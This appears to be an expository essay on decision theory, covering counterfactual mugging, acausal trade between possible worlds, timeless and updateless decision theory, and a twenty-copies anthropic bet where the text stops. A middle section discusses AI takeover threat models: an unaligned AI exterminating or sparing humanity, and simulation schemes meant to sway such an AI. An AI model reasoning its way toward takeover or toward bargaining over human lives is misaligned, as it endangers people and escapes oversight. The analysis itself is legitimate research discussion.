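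Nesov ruled out one easy justification for paying. If the coin were quantum and Everett's many-worlds interpretation were correct, your $100 would have made real people rich in the branches where the coin came up heads. Nesov therefore stipulated that the coin comes up the same way in nearly all branches, so almost nobody receives the $10,000 and the benefit of paying is purely counterfactual.

This makes the puzzle harder than earlier ones. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem get a million dollars, as do people who leave the thousand in Drescher's transparent boxes, and Parfit's hitchhiker is alive when he pays his driver. But everyone who pays Omega is $100 poorer than someone who refused in the same position, so the argument that one-boxers get rich has no counterpart here unless you count worlds that didn't happen. According to LessWrong's summary of the problem, Nesov pointed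 out that the forum's motto, that rationalists should win, could be taken as advice to refuse.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay. Paying can't cause anything good, and once you have seen tails, it isn't evidence of anything good either. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory favours paying because that was the better policy before the toss. In July 2009, another contributor wrote in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* that Nesov had stirred up "the biggest hornet's nest" they had seen on the site.

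A commenter defended paying by describing the meeting you would have had if the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argued that because the two meetings were equally likely before the toss, you should want to be that sort of person, and that sort of person pays when asked. Another commenter replied that the situation in question was different because the coin had already landed. The two outcomes were no longer equally likely, and with no second round, paying could not improve the odds of anything.

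Causal decision theorists can reply, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that it may be rational to become someone who pays and still irrational to pay. The defence of paying works only if the kind of agent you should have wanted to be determines what you should do now.

A third commenter tried a more ordinary version of the case. A company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Ninety-eight tickets have already lost when the company's van arrives at your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one of the last two for you with his own money, and it loses. The commenter asked whether you owe Bob $100. Most of those who replied thought you did, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But unlike Omega, Bob spent money on you, and you will go on living next door to him. Your chance of the prize also didn't depend on whether you would have paid him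 back, whereas in Omega's game it does, and this is the game's central feature.

The most damaging objection involved a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have *refused* Omega. The argument was that since either disposition could be rewarded, there is no reason to prefer one over the other. If the being you will meet is No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Defenders of paying answered that No-mega can be ignored because in the puzzle Omega is standing in front of you. Their opponents found this inconsistent, because the argument for paying requires you to ignore how the coin landed but take Omega's arrival into account.

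The defenders could answer that more carefully. A policy can tell you to do different things when you see different things, and "pay if Omega asks" affects what you get wherever some being responds to that policy. Paying is worthwhile if beings who respond as Omega does are more common, or pay better, than beings who respond as No-mega does. That seems right, but it means the $4,950 calculation is incomplete, because whether you should pay also depends on what predictors you think there are. The same question comes up when the being on the other side of the deal is itself only a possibility.

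### From two rooms to two worlds

In June, Nesov applied the lesson more widely in the comments on Wei Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), a post that questioned one of the assumptions behind the usual practice of weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. The Axiom of Independence holds that you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a lottery that gives you A with probability *p* and C otherwise to one that gives you B with probability *p* and C otherwise. This means that what would have happened in some other possible world should not affect what you prefer in this one. Dai found that reasonable when *p* measures your uncertainty about which world is actual, because only one of them is.

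He thought it broke down for *indexical* uncertainty, uncertainty about where or when you are within a world. In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C. The value of getting vaccine A depends on what the person in the other room gets, so you can't value the result in each room separately and then average over your chances of being in each. If you value the results in both rooms together, you don't need to know those chances.

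Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, "as possible worlds can trade with each other". He wrote that independence was an approximation, good enough for minds like ours but bound to fail as agents learn to study counterfactuals. Unlike two rooms in the same world, two possible worlds can't affect each other physically, so what happens in one can depend on the other only if somebody in the first can work out what would happen in the second. Omega does this when it decides whether to pay you on heads by working out what you would do on tails.

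A sceptic in the thread saw no reason in the mugging to believe in trade between worlds. The sceptic argued that you should keep your $100 because the game is over, and that if your possible future states seem to interact, you have represented them wrongly and nothing is wrong with the standard model. The second complaint is fair. If you describe the options as whole policies, you are choosing between a lottery over −$100 and $10,000 and getting nothing for certain, and the axiom applies to that choice as it does to any other.

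But Nesov also wanted people to choose between whole strategies, so that there is "only one global decision" and each action is a part of it. Another commenter thought you could obviously reopen that decision once you knew which world you were in, since more information lets you choose a better algorithm. On this view, you would make yourself a payer before the toss, then keep the $100 after it and become a payer for the future if you expected to meet Omega again. Nesov answered that you could have adopted any such rule before the toss, as a clause that takes effect on tails, because whatever you do on seeing tails is what you were already going to do, even if you had never thought about it.

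He then extended the idea in stages. One person acting at different times is like several agents who share preferences and cooperate, with the person's history carrying information between them. A person and her counterparts in other possible worlds can cooperate in the same way. Nesov thought the same process should also cover agents with different preferences, including those in worlds that never came about. This last extension is the boldest, because two agents who want different things have no single point of view from which to add up gains and losses, as you do in the mugging, where the $100 and the $10,000 are both yours.

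### Two agents on either side of a fork

Nesov answered the sceptic with an example. A single history leads with equal probability to one of two worlds. Agent A develops in one and agent B in the other. Each must choose between producing an amount U1 of what it values itself and a larger amount U2 of what the other values. Let U1 be 1 and U2 be 3.

If each agent looks after itself, A gets 1 in A's world and nothing in B's world. Judged from before the fork, that is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to A, and likewise to B. If each works for the other, A gets nothing in its own world but 3 in B's world, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so each agent's expected value triples. Nesov said that this "maps directly on the concept of trade", since each party does what it can do most efficiently for the other. The table includes the remaining combinations, with A's expected value first in each cell and B's second.

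| | B works for A | B works for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A works for B** | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 |
| **A works for itself** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The sceptic immediately recognized this as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the two agents in separate possible worlds like prisoners in separate cells. The prisoners have no reason to expect each other to cooperate, and he complained that Nesov hadn't given the agents one either. He granted that both agents would be better off if they cooperated, but pointed out that this doesn't guarantee they will.

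Nesov accepted that each agent must be able to tell whether the other would keep its side of the deal, an ability that the mugging simply grants to Omega. If A thinks B's choice will match its own with probability *p*, whichever choice A makes, then working for B has the higher expected value when *p* exceeds two thirds. So the example shows that worlds would gain by trading if agents in them could predict each other well enough, but not that they do trade. In 2009 nobody in the thread could explain how agents would make such predictions, and the proposals of the next few years were largely attempts to do so.

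Another commenter objected that A can't do anything for B in a world where B doesn't exist, because B can't use whatever A makes there. Nesov replied that this confuses value with goods. Utility, the number that an agent tries to make as large as possible, measures how well things have gone by the agent's standards, and those standards may cover places where the agent isn't present. People care about what happens after they die, for instance, and hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life in exchange for the eternal torture of everybody who outlives them.

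The commenter offered a counterexample from his own preferences, some of which apply only while he is around to enjoy the result. He withdrew it when he saw that Nesov had stipulated that A can produce what B values, but added that he had a vague feeling that the argument had been applied where this assumption didn't hold.

His feeling was justified. The world after your death will be real, which makes it easy to care about. But if A's world is the one that came about, then B's world doesn't exist, and A is making sacrifices for benefits that nobody ever produces. A can say that this doesn't matter, because it cares about possible worlds in proportion to their probability. But an agent that cares only about the world it turns out to be in isn't making any obvious mistake, and it has no motive to trade with B.

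Nesov had a fallback argument for people like that. Whatever you care about now, he argued, you would have wanted to commit yourself to the trade if you had considered it in advance. Going through with it is therefore *reflectively consistent*, meaning that you would not have wished to change the way you decide. This is convincing for the mugging, because you existed before the toss. It is weaker for A and B, because neither existed before the fork. Nobody could have made the commitment on A's behalf, so A would have to adopt the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know whether A will ever exist. Some people will think that an impartial agent ought to do this, while others will think that A is entitled to take its own existence for granted.

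### One compromise for every agent everywhere

Dai concluded from Nesov's claim that every sufficiently intelligent and reflective agent in every possible world would end up with the same preferences, a compromise between all the preferences there are. Yudkowsky had argued that two agents who know each other's source code, the program that fixes what each will do, should cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai pointed out that agents can cooperate by adopting a common set of preferences. Each agent pursues a mixture of both agents' goals instead of only its own, on the understanding that the other will too. If possible worlds can trade, an agent can do this with a counterfactual agent when each has identified the other. Agents could reach the compromise between all preferences by repeating this step or by doing it all at once.

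Nesov agreed that his view had this consequence, but he thought Dai's description was misleading because no agent needs to change what it wants. You can describe three cooperating agents as three agents, as one agent plus a merged pair, or as a single merged agent, and their behaviour is the same. He called merging "just a way of looking at the system". The distinction matters because an agent that had replaced its goals with a compromise would keep serving the compromise even if the others stopped, while an agent that keeps its own goals has a reason to act for the others only as long as their help depends on it.

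He placed a condition on the system. The cooperation of all the agents should be a *Pareto improvement* over what any smaller group could achieve by cooperating among themselves, meaning it should leave some better off and nobody worse off. Dai, who was just learning cooperative game theory, recognized this as the *core*. An outcome is in the core if no player or group of players could do better by making their own arrangements.

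Nesov doubted the comparison at first, because he thought the core required stability and he had in mind an outcome that people might gain by deserting. Dai explained with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives nothing, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Mutual cooperation is in the core even though a player could get 3 by defecting against a cooperator, because a player who leaves the agreement loses the other's cooperation and can't get the 3 on her own. Dai pictured one phase in which players make agreements and anyone may leave, then another in which they act and nobody can deviate.

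The core fits Nesov's condition well, but it can contain more than one deal, or none. In the example of A and B, it contains the even exchange worth 1.5 to each. It also contains an exchange in which B works entirely for A and A spends only half its effort on B, which is worth 1.75 to A and 0.75 to B. Both agents still do better than the 0.5 they could get alone, and no alternative would be better for both. With more than two players, the core may be empty. For example, if any two of three people can claim a dollar by agreeing how to split it, then however they divide it, some pair could have done better together. A compromise among all agents in all worlds might be impossible for the same reason, and Dai's argument that repeated deals lead to a single set of preferences doesn't rule this out.

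Nesov suggested that the "weights" in the compromise, which set how the gains are divided, would come from how much control each agent has over the world. For counterfactual agents, he thought the weight would roughly follow the probability that an agent with those preferences came to exist. Dai took this to mean that probability determines bargaining power.

A variation on the example of A and B shows why. Suppose that A's world had a 90% chance of coming about and B's had 10%, and that either agent can split its effort. If B works entirely for A, this is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to A. A would lose 0.9 by switching completely to B's goals, so it will agree to devote at most a third of its effort to them. B would lose only 0.1 by switching and would gain 2.7 times whatever fraction of its effort A offers, so it will accept as little as 4%. B therefore works entirely for A in return for between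 4% and 33% of A's effort. When the two worlds were equally probable, B would have insisted on at least a third of A's effort and might have got all of it.

Dai asked whether the rule for choosing a point in that range would have to be uniquely fair or obvious, so that agents who never talk to each other could all arrive at it, and whether Nesov had one in mind. Nesov did not have one yet. Later writers took up this problem in more detail.

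Another participant was exasperated by the lack of a precise formulation. He reduced the mugging to two exercises. In one, you submit a program that prints 0 or 1, and you lose $100 if it prints 1. In the other, if your program prints 1, you gain $10,000 or lose $100 with equal probability. The best program for the first prints 0, and the best for the second prints 1. He accused Nesov and Yudkowsky of insisting, "for grand reasons related to philosophy and AI", that a single program must be best for both, and he asked for one equally exact problem to which their ideas applied non-trivially. Nesov said that the work was in progress and that he would have written it up if he could state everything clearly.

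The two exercises capture the disagreement about the mugging, because they differ only in whether the coin has landed. But they leave out the predictor, who is the reason that what you would do in the first exercise might affect what you get in the second.

A reader later asked in the same thread whether "cooperation" was the right word for agents who never interact causally. Nesov agreed that it would be better to speak only of "some acausal morally relevant interaction", in which the agents work on their own goals. He also rejected his 2009 account of preference, which he now thought had described preference as a magical substance present in parts of things.

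### A paperclip maximizer that brings humanity back

Nesov briefly mentioned an application. The forum's writers worried that somebody would build an *unfriendly* AI, one that is very capable but does not pursue what humans value, before anybody built a friendly one. Suppose this happens, and the AI is a paperclip maximizer that wipes out humanity. Later, it improves its way of making decisions until it is reflectively consistent, and it looks back at its history. It notices that people might have built a friendly AI instead. The friendly AI, in the world where it exists, would be willing to make some paperclips if paperclip maximizers in other worlds did something for humans. So the paperclip maximizer sets aside part of its resources, reconstructs humanity from whatever information survives, and leaves it a share of the future.

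Nesov partly credited Rolf Nelson, who had earlier suggested a way to deter unfriendly AIs. In Nesov's version, our share depends on how likely we were to build a friendly AI, so work on friendly AI is useful even in the worlds where it fails. He said he ought to write a post about it.

The exchange between A and B produces a gain only because the example stipulates that U2 is larger than U1. In the paperclip case, a friendly AI can make a planet into paperclips about as easily as a paperclip maximizer can, so the gain has to come from what humans value. If the friendly AI controls billions of galaxies, giving up one planet hardly hurts us, but a single planet for the last survivors in a lost world could matter to us enormously. The paperclip maximizer cares only about the number of paperclips, so it comes out ahead as long as it receives slightly more planets' worth, weighted by probability,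 than it gives away. If humans also valued resources in strict proportion to their quantity, there would be nothing to trade.

One commenter, orthonormal, found the proposal fishy because human values are a tiny part of the space of possible preferences. If a paperclip maximizer compromised with every preference in that space, humanity's share would be negligible, and if it gave more weight to simpler preferences, human morality might be too complicated to be worth considering.

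Nesov replied that a preference's share depends on the probability that somebody launches an AI that has it, not on whether the preference is possible, simple or human. There was supposedly a fair chance that people would succeed in building a friendly AI, so its share would be fair too. "Humans in themselves claim no power," he added.

Another participant pressed the point by asking who calculates these probabilities, and starting from when. If the AI can look back to a moment when a friendly AI was still possible, they argued, it can look back further, to a time when humanity might never have evolved. From that earlier time, our preferences are again insignificant among all the others.

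Nesov's second, better answer was that a paperclip maximizer cares about counterfactual agents only if they would help it in exchange for its help. He suggested that long before the first AI, the information about which AIs might arise is too sparse or scrambled for anyone to work out what they would want or whether they would cooperate, and most of those possibilities average out to nothing in particular. A friendly AI that people nearly built shares almost all of its history with the paperclip maximizer, so it is one of the few counterfactual partners that the maximizer could model in any detail.

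This makes the vast space of preferences less of a problem, but it makes the proposal depend on predictability as well as probability. A paperclip maximizer would have to predict what an AI that nobody finished would have done, in a world the maximizer has since dismantled, reliably enough to justify giving up resources. Both answers also assume that humanity had a "nontrivial" chance of success, which became the main point of contention when people returned to the idea.

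### The later dispute over whether an AI would spare us

The idea that an unfriendly AI might have such reasons to leave us alone kept circulating. *Message to Any Future AI* is addressed to AI systems, and one reason it gives an AI not to destroy humanity is a "great universal deal" between humans, AIs, aliens, the owners of any simulations and the AI's own future versions. This deal is similar to the global compromise that Dai had inferred, and a version of the message posted in November 2017 links to the June 2009 thread.

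Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), rejected the hope in 2022. He favoured the kind of decision theory that recommends one-boxing and cooperating with copies, but thought that people had mistaken it for good nature. An agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem will take both if someone has filled them with no regard to what she will do, because the contents don't depend on her choice. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer will give humans something only if it expects more paperclips as a result. If people launch it without being able to tell whether it would repay them, their decision to launch it didn't depend on its generosity, so it gains nothing by being generous.

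This is a strong argument against expecting a reward for having built the AI. It doesn't apply to Nesov's trade, in which the maximizer's partner is a superintelligent friendly AI that might be very good at predicting what paperclip maximizers do. Soares separately argued that kindly partners elsewhere in the multiverse who want more flourishing civilizations should create them in worlds that friendly AIs already run, because this would take fewer resources than getting a paperclip maximizer to make room for one here. He conceded that someone with vast resources might still trade for a small haven, but he thought help from ordinary aliens was more likely. An AI that had stored scans of human brains might meet aliens willing to trade for them, and that trade would need no special decision theory.

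David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends a version of the trade in which humanity uses simulations to decide whether to reward an AI. "Unaligned" is the later word for "unfriendly". If humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and spreads through a large part of the universe, it would run many simulations of civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. These would be realistic enough that a newly powerful AI couldn't tell whether it was in one. If an unaligned AI took over in a simulation but left the people on Earth alive and free, and altered its own code so that it would never harm them, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it would get at best a server to run on.

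An unaligned AI that takes over a real Earth can't be sure that the Earth is real. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if the Earth is real and gains ten if the AI is in one of the simulations. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it should spare us whenever it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven.

Matolcsi thinks this is basically what people mean by acausal trade between the worlds where we succeed and the worlds where we fail, and some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that one in a thousand civilizations like ours succeeds, so that there are 999 real takeovers for each success. If each successful civilization runs a hundred simulations, an unaligned AI should think it is ten times as likely to be in a real takeover as in a simulated one, which makes sparing humanity just worthwhile. The successful civilization gives up a thousand planets and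 999 lost civilizations keep one planet each, so saving each lost Earth takes a little more than a planet's worth of paperclips. The simulations are a way to compensate the AIs without either side having to predict the other across worlds.

By the same arithmetic, the scheme fails if success is rare enough, because the survivors have too little to trade. Soares had made this argument in terms of Everett branches, in comments that Matolcsi quotes. You might give humanity a 20% chance because you think a fifth of the branches that start from today end well. Or you might think today's situation already settles the outcome in nearly every branch, and be 20% confident that the outcome is good. Soares leaned towards the second view. If the outcome is settled against us, so that survival would take seventy-five lucky quantum coin tosses in a row, there is one surviving branch for roughly every 4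 × 10^22 lost ones. Even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for each lost world.

Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that. He also disagrees with counting only civilizations whose histories diverge from ours from today onward. The AI's reasoning requires only civilizations similar enough to ours to think of the same scheme, including ones whose histories diverged from ours two centuries ago. This is a good reply if the wider group does contain more successes. One critic in the discussion that followed suspected that it might not, because whatever makes us fail could make most similar civilizations fail too.

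The critics also asked why survivors would spend resources on saving us in particular. A world can go wrong in immensely many ways, and almost any lost civilization that the survivors imagine will never have existed. The reply was that the AI can't tell real histories from merely plausible ones any better than the simulators can, so this uncertainty doesn't change the AI's odds of being in a simulation. If half of all civilizations succeed and each success simulates two takeovers, then two thirds of the AIs in this position are in simulations, however many kinds of world there are.

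Soares raised a related difficulty. Some unaligned AIs would want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, so the survivors wouldn't know what to offer the one that destroyed the world they hoped to save. Matolcsi's scheme deals with this because the simulators can examine the AI they are simulating to find out what it wants.

Soares and Matolcsi disagree most sharply about whether the survivors *would* make the trade. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, which would make trading for lost Earths a bad use of resources. Matolcsi accepts that a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much happiness as possible wherever it is, should turn the deal down. But he thinks that many people would give up a few planets so that their friends' children could live, and that even a small minority of them could give up enough. Whether the survivors would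 trade is another form of the requirement that U2 exceed U1, and it depends on human values, so it can't be answered with decision theory.

The survivors might also not keep to the plan when the time came. By then they would be safe, and keeping to it would benefit no one in their own world except the AIs they had created for the purpose. They would be in the position of someone whom Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed. Matolcsi promises that he would keep to the plan if he lived to see that future. He published the scheme partly so that a future AI might read it and raise its estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation.

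In Nesov's story, the AI kills everyone first and thinks about counterfactuals afterwards. Matolcsi's AI has to restrain itself early, before it is smart enough to recognize a simulation, so his proposal has different drawbacks. The delay lets some galaxies drift out of reach. Using an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi puts the loss at about one part in five billion of the reachable universe for each year of delay, or at most one part in a hundred million if rival aliens are also expanding. He thinks the survivors could compensate for that loss too.

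The early restraint answers another criticism of the acausal version, that an AI in the middle of taking over may not yet be able to predict what agents in other worlds would do, so its choices at that stage wouldn't depend on theirs. The AI doesn't need to make such predictions to show restraint, but it does have to take seriously the possibility that its surroundings are simulated. It must also think that friendly successors of humanity are more likely to be running the simulation than simulators with some other purpose. Soares saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for, say, achieving its own goals efficiently.

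Matolcsi's offer also allows for something like Nesov's ending. He would give the full ten planets to an AI that leaves people alone and fewer to one that kills some of them while taking power. An AI that kills everyone but runs copies of their minds would get two, if the copies are conscious. He doesn't expect even the full offer to prevent a violent takeover. An AI that fears rivals will care more about winning than about a few planets, so it may use weapons of mass destruction if they improve its chances.

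The more recent *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats "acausal compensation" as one of several considerations. An AI that cared nothing for people and had no outside incentive to spare them would probably kill everyone as a side effect of industrial expansion. An AI might keep people alive if it cared about them even slightly, or if it would be rewarded for doing so by aliens it meets in this universe or by partners it can never meet. On the other hand, it might kill many people because that makes a takeover easier, or because it wants them dead.

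## Copies, timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2010

When Nesov claimed in June 2009 that possible worlds can trade, nobody had written down a rule under which an agent would take part. Yudkowsky had been mentioning a "timeless decision theory" for some time but hadn't published it, so other contributors had to guess what it contained. In August, Wei Dai posted his own theory, which people came to call updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky posted a summary of his theory on 19 August and published a long paper on it in 2010.

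Timeless and updateless decision theory both treat an agent as a computation, a fixed procedure that turns what the agent knows into a choice. The same computation may run in several places, and under both theories the agent should choose as if it settled the result everywhere the computation runs. The theories differ on whether the agent should still consider worlds that its observations have ruled out.

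### A node for the computation

Drescher needed a relation that connects your choice to a stranger's matching choice but doesn't connect your smoking to your genes. Yudkowsky built one from causal diagrams, which statisticians use to work out what would happen if they intervened in a system. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. If you know all the causes of two variables, and neither affects the other, then learning the value of one shouldn't help you predict the other.

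In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky describes a case that doesn't fit this rule. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, but you haven't worked out the answer. Someone reliable tells you that it is either 669186 or 669168, and you give each a 50% chance. Since you know the complete state of both machines, the rule implies that you should treat their displays as independent. You should then give a 25% chance to Mongolia showing 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. A ticket that pays $100 in that event should be worth $25 to you, but you wouldn't pay 10 cents for it.

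You don't know the answer to 678 × 987, and that answer is relevant to both machines. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for it, with an arrow to each display. If you see one display, you learn the node's value and therefore what the other display shows. The node stands for your ignorance of the answer, and he includes it because this ignorance behaves just as ignorance of a common cause would. He doesn't think the number physically affects the displays.

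### One-boxing without giving up gum

Yudkowsky represents decisions in the same way. Andy is a mind that runs on a computer, so the predictor in Newcomb's problem can copy him exactly. The predictor copies him at 7 a.m., puts the copy through the same scene, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. The important arrows are these:

- result of Andy's decision computation → the copy's choice → contents of the opaque box
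- result of Andy's decision computation → Andy's choice at 8 a.m.

To work out what would happen if Andy acted differently, a causal theorist cuts the arrows into Andy's choice at 8 a.m. and sets that node by hand. The contents of the box stay the same, so taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky tells the agent to "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That means setting the node for the computation and letting the change run down both arrows. As a formula, the agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

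Σ U(*o*) × P(if this computation returned *a*, *o* would happen | everything else the agent knows),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o* and U(*o*) is how much the agent values each. If Andy's computation returned "one box", the copy would have taken one box and Andy would get $1,000,000. If it returned "both", he would get $1,000. So it returns "one box", in the copy and in Andy.

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the causal theorist is that she imagines a world in which one computation gives two results, as if 678 × 987 had one value in Mongolia and another on Neptune. But his own theory also involves impossible worlds. Andy's computation is deterministic, so it can return only one result, yet Andy has to imagine the others in order to choose. Yudkowsky admits this and says the difference is that Andy doesn't yet know which of his imagined worlds are impossible.

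He also admits that no experiment can decide between the theories. Both can correctly predict the consequences of the act the agent performs, and they disagree only about acts the agent doesn't perform. He invites the causal theorist to try taking one box. She can answer that in a fair test, some outside force unknown to the predictor would press the one-box button for her, and she would get nothing. Choosing between these tests again requires deciding what to hold fixed, so the diagram makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it.

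The node does help with the smoking gene. Yudkowsky uses chewing gum instead of smoking, because everyone knows that smoking does cause cancer. In his version, a gene makes people want gum and also causes fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum protects them a little. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, but most chewers have the gene, so about 90% of chewers die, compared with about 10% of people who don't chew. On the simple evidential calculation, you should therefore avoid gum.

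In Yudkowsky's diagram, the gene may affect *which* computation a person runs, just as a factory may determine which sum a calculator does. The gene doesn't affect the result of that computation, and the result doesn't affect the gene. If your computation returned "avoid gum", everyone who decides as you do would avoid gum. Just as many of them would have the gene as if they chewed it, but more of them would die, so you should chew it. Leslie had drawn the same distinction, without much argument, between quasi-causing a twin's similar behaviour and quasi-causing the twin's disease.

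Timeless decision theory works here because the story specifies where the arrows in the diagram go. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his summary that he had no general method for drawing the diagram when computations depend on one another, are uncertainly correlated, or reason about one another without simulating each other exactly. Those are the cases that matter for cooperating with strangers in other universes.

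### Two players with one answer

Yudkowsky presents timeless decision theory as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality, which can give mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma "under certain circumstances". When both players run the same computation, a single node represents its result, with arrows to both players' moves. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each player gets $3 if the result is "cooperate" and $1 if it is "defect", so the computation returns "cooperate".

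Hofstadter had left the step of picking C unexplained. A timeless agent picks C because she judges each possible answer by what would follow if every instance of her computation gave it. The diagram doesn't include distance, so a copy of you who plays the same game in a galaxy whose light will never reach us has the same arrow to his move as a copy in the next room.

Without the arrow, the dominance argument applies and the theory recommends defecting. Usually you won't be sure whether the arrow is there. Suppose she runs your computation with probability *q*, and otherwise defects whatever you do. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1, so you should cooperate if *q* is above a third. If she would otherwise cooperate whatever you do, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so you should cooperate only if *q* is above a half. The threshold is higher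 in the second case because you gain more by defecting against someone who cooperates.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai approached the same problems from a programmer's perspective. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), he asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. He then asks what the consequences are of returning one Y rather than another.

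The consequences of S returning Y on input X include what happens in any program that runs S on X, because that program will continue with Y. They also include what happens in programs that run different code whose answers always match those of S, match on some inputs, or match only in their first character. Dai then treats the physical universe as a program of this kind. The AI doesn't know which universe it is in, so it has a list of world-programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and preferences about how each should run.

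If *E* stands for one complete way in which all the world-programs might run, Dai's rule is to return the output

Y* = the Y that maximizes Σ P_Y(*E*) × U(*E*),

where P_Y(*E*) is the probability that the worlds run as in *E* if S returns Y on input X, and U(*E*) is how good that would be. The theory is "updateless" because X never changes the list of worlds or their weights. Dai left two parts of it open. The AI needs a "mathematical intuition" to estimate P_Y, since nobody can work out every consequence of a computation, and it needs some way to turn vague preferences about the world into exact preferences about programs.

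Updateless decision theory easily solves Nesov's Counterfactual Mugging, in which Omega flips a coin, asks for $100 on tails, and pays $10,000 on heads if it predicts that the person would have paid on tails. Dai wrote the problem as a short program that starts the AI with $100. If the AI returns "pay" when it sees tails, it ends with nothing in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 in both, so it pays. Seeing tails gives the AI no reason to ignore the heads world, because Omega's prediction there depends on what the AI returns when it sees tails.

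An agent who follows timeless decision theory, as Yudkowsky first stated it, refuses to pay. The formula takes as given everything else the agent knows, and by the time Omega asks, she knows that the coin landed tails. If her computation returned "pay", Omega would have predicted that she would pay, but the prediction affects her money only on heads, which she now gives a probability of zero. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Yudkowsky wrote that his theory still had open problems and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with the updateless approach.

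Dai included an example to show that his AI still learns even though it does not update on evidence. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. The AI sees each ball as it is drawn. Before each draw, it states a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores better the closer it comes to the truth. The best answer is always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is also what ordinary updating would give. After one red ball, for example, the AI answers 4/9. Its answer to "one red ball so far" has no effect in worlds where the first ball was white, so those worlds don't change which answer is best. Updating is a shortcut that works when your response to one observation makes no difference in worlds where you would have observed something else. Omega's game does not meet that condition, and neither would any trade between worlds.

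As first stated, the rule picks one output for one input, and this causes trouble when copies need to act differently. Suppose that you and a copy wake up with the numbers 1 and 2, and you each get $10 only if you press different buttons. Working out the best reply to "you are number 1" on its own gives you no reason to prefer either button, and your copy is in the same position, so you may both press the left one. In February 2010 Dai published a correction under which the agent chooses a whole map *f* from inputs to outputs,

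*f** = the *f* that maximizes Σ P_*f*(*E*) × U(*E*),

and then looks up its own input in the map. The best map sends 1 and 2 to different buttons, and two copies that break ties in the same way will pick the same map. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions formally, as UDT1 and UDT1.1. A commenter on the original post had already suggested something similar, that an AI should do whatever its creator would have entered for that input in a giant table of answers. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

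Someone can accept all these calculations and still think it irrational to pay Omega. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses the successor to Yudkowsky's theory, Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both transparent boxes. He would judge an act by what it gets you in the situation you are in, whereas Dai's rule judges a policy by what it gets across all the worlds on the list.

The case for trading with worlds that didn't come about also depends partly on how the list is set up. The AI has preferences about how P₁ and P₂ should run, and it fixes them before it sees anything. A person who says "I care only about the world I turn out to be in" can't express that as a weight on P₁ or P₂, because she doesn't know beforehand which one it will be. Under the theory, agents should therefore trade with worlds that didn't come about if they already care about those worlds, but the theory can't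 represent an agent who doesn't. Dai also suggested that the list should by default include every mathematical structure, as in the most speculative level of Tegmark's multiverse. He thought we couldn't rule out that all of them physically exist, or that we simply have preferences about them whether or not they do. For an agent with such a list, the calculation is the same whether a trading partner is real or merely possible.

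### Twenty copies and a bet

Yudkowsky soon found that updating causes problems even when nobody makes predictions. His post *Outlawing Anthropics* (September 2009) is about *anthropic* evidence, which is what you learn from the fact that you exist, or that you are in one place rather than another.

You go to sleep and someone makes twenty copies of you. A coin flip determines how many wake in green rooms and how many in red. Each copy in a green room must say whether to accept a bet that pays $1 to every copy in a green room and takes $3 from every copy in a red room. The bet goes ahead only if all the copies in green rooms say yes. You care about all twenty copies equally.

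| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies in green rooms** | 18 | 2 |
| **Copies in red rooms** | 2 | 18 |
| **Total if the bet goes ahead** | 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12 | 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52 |

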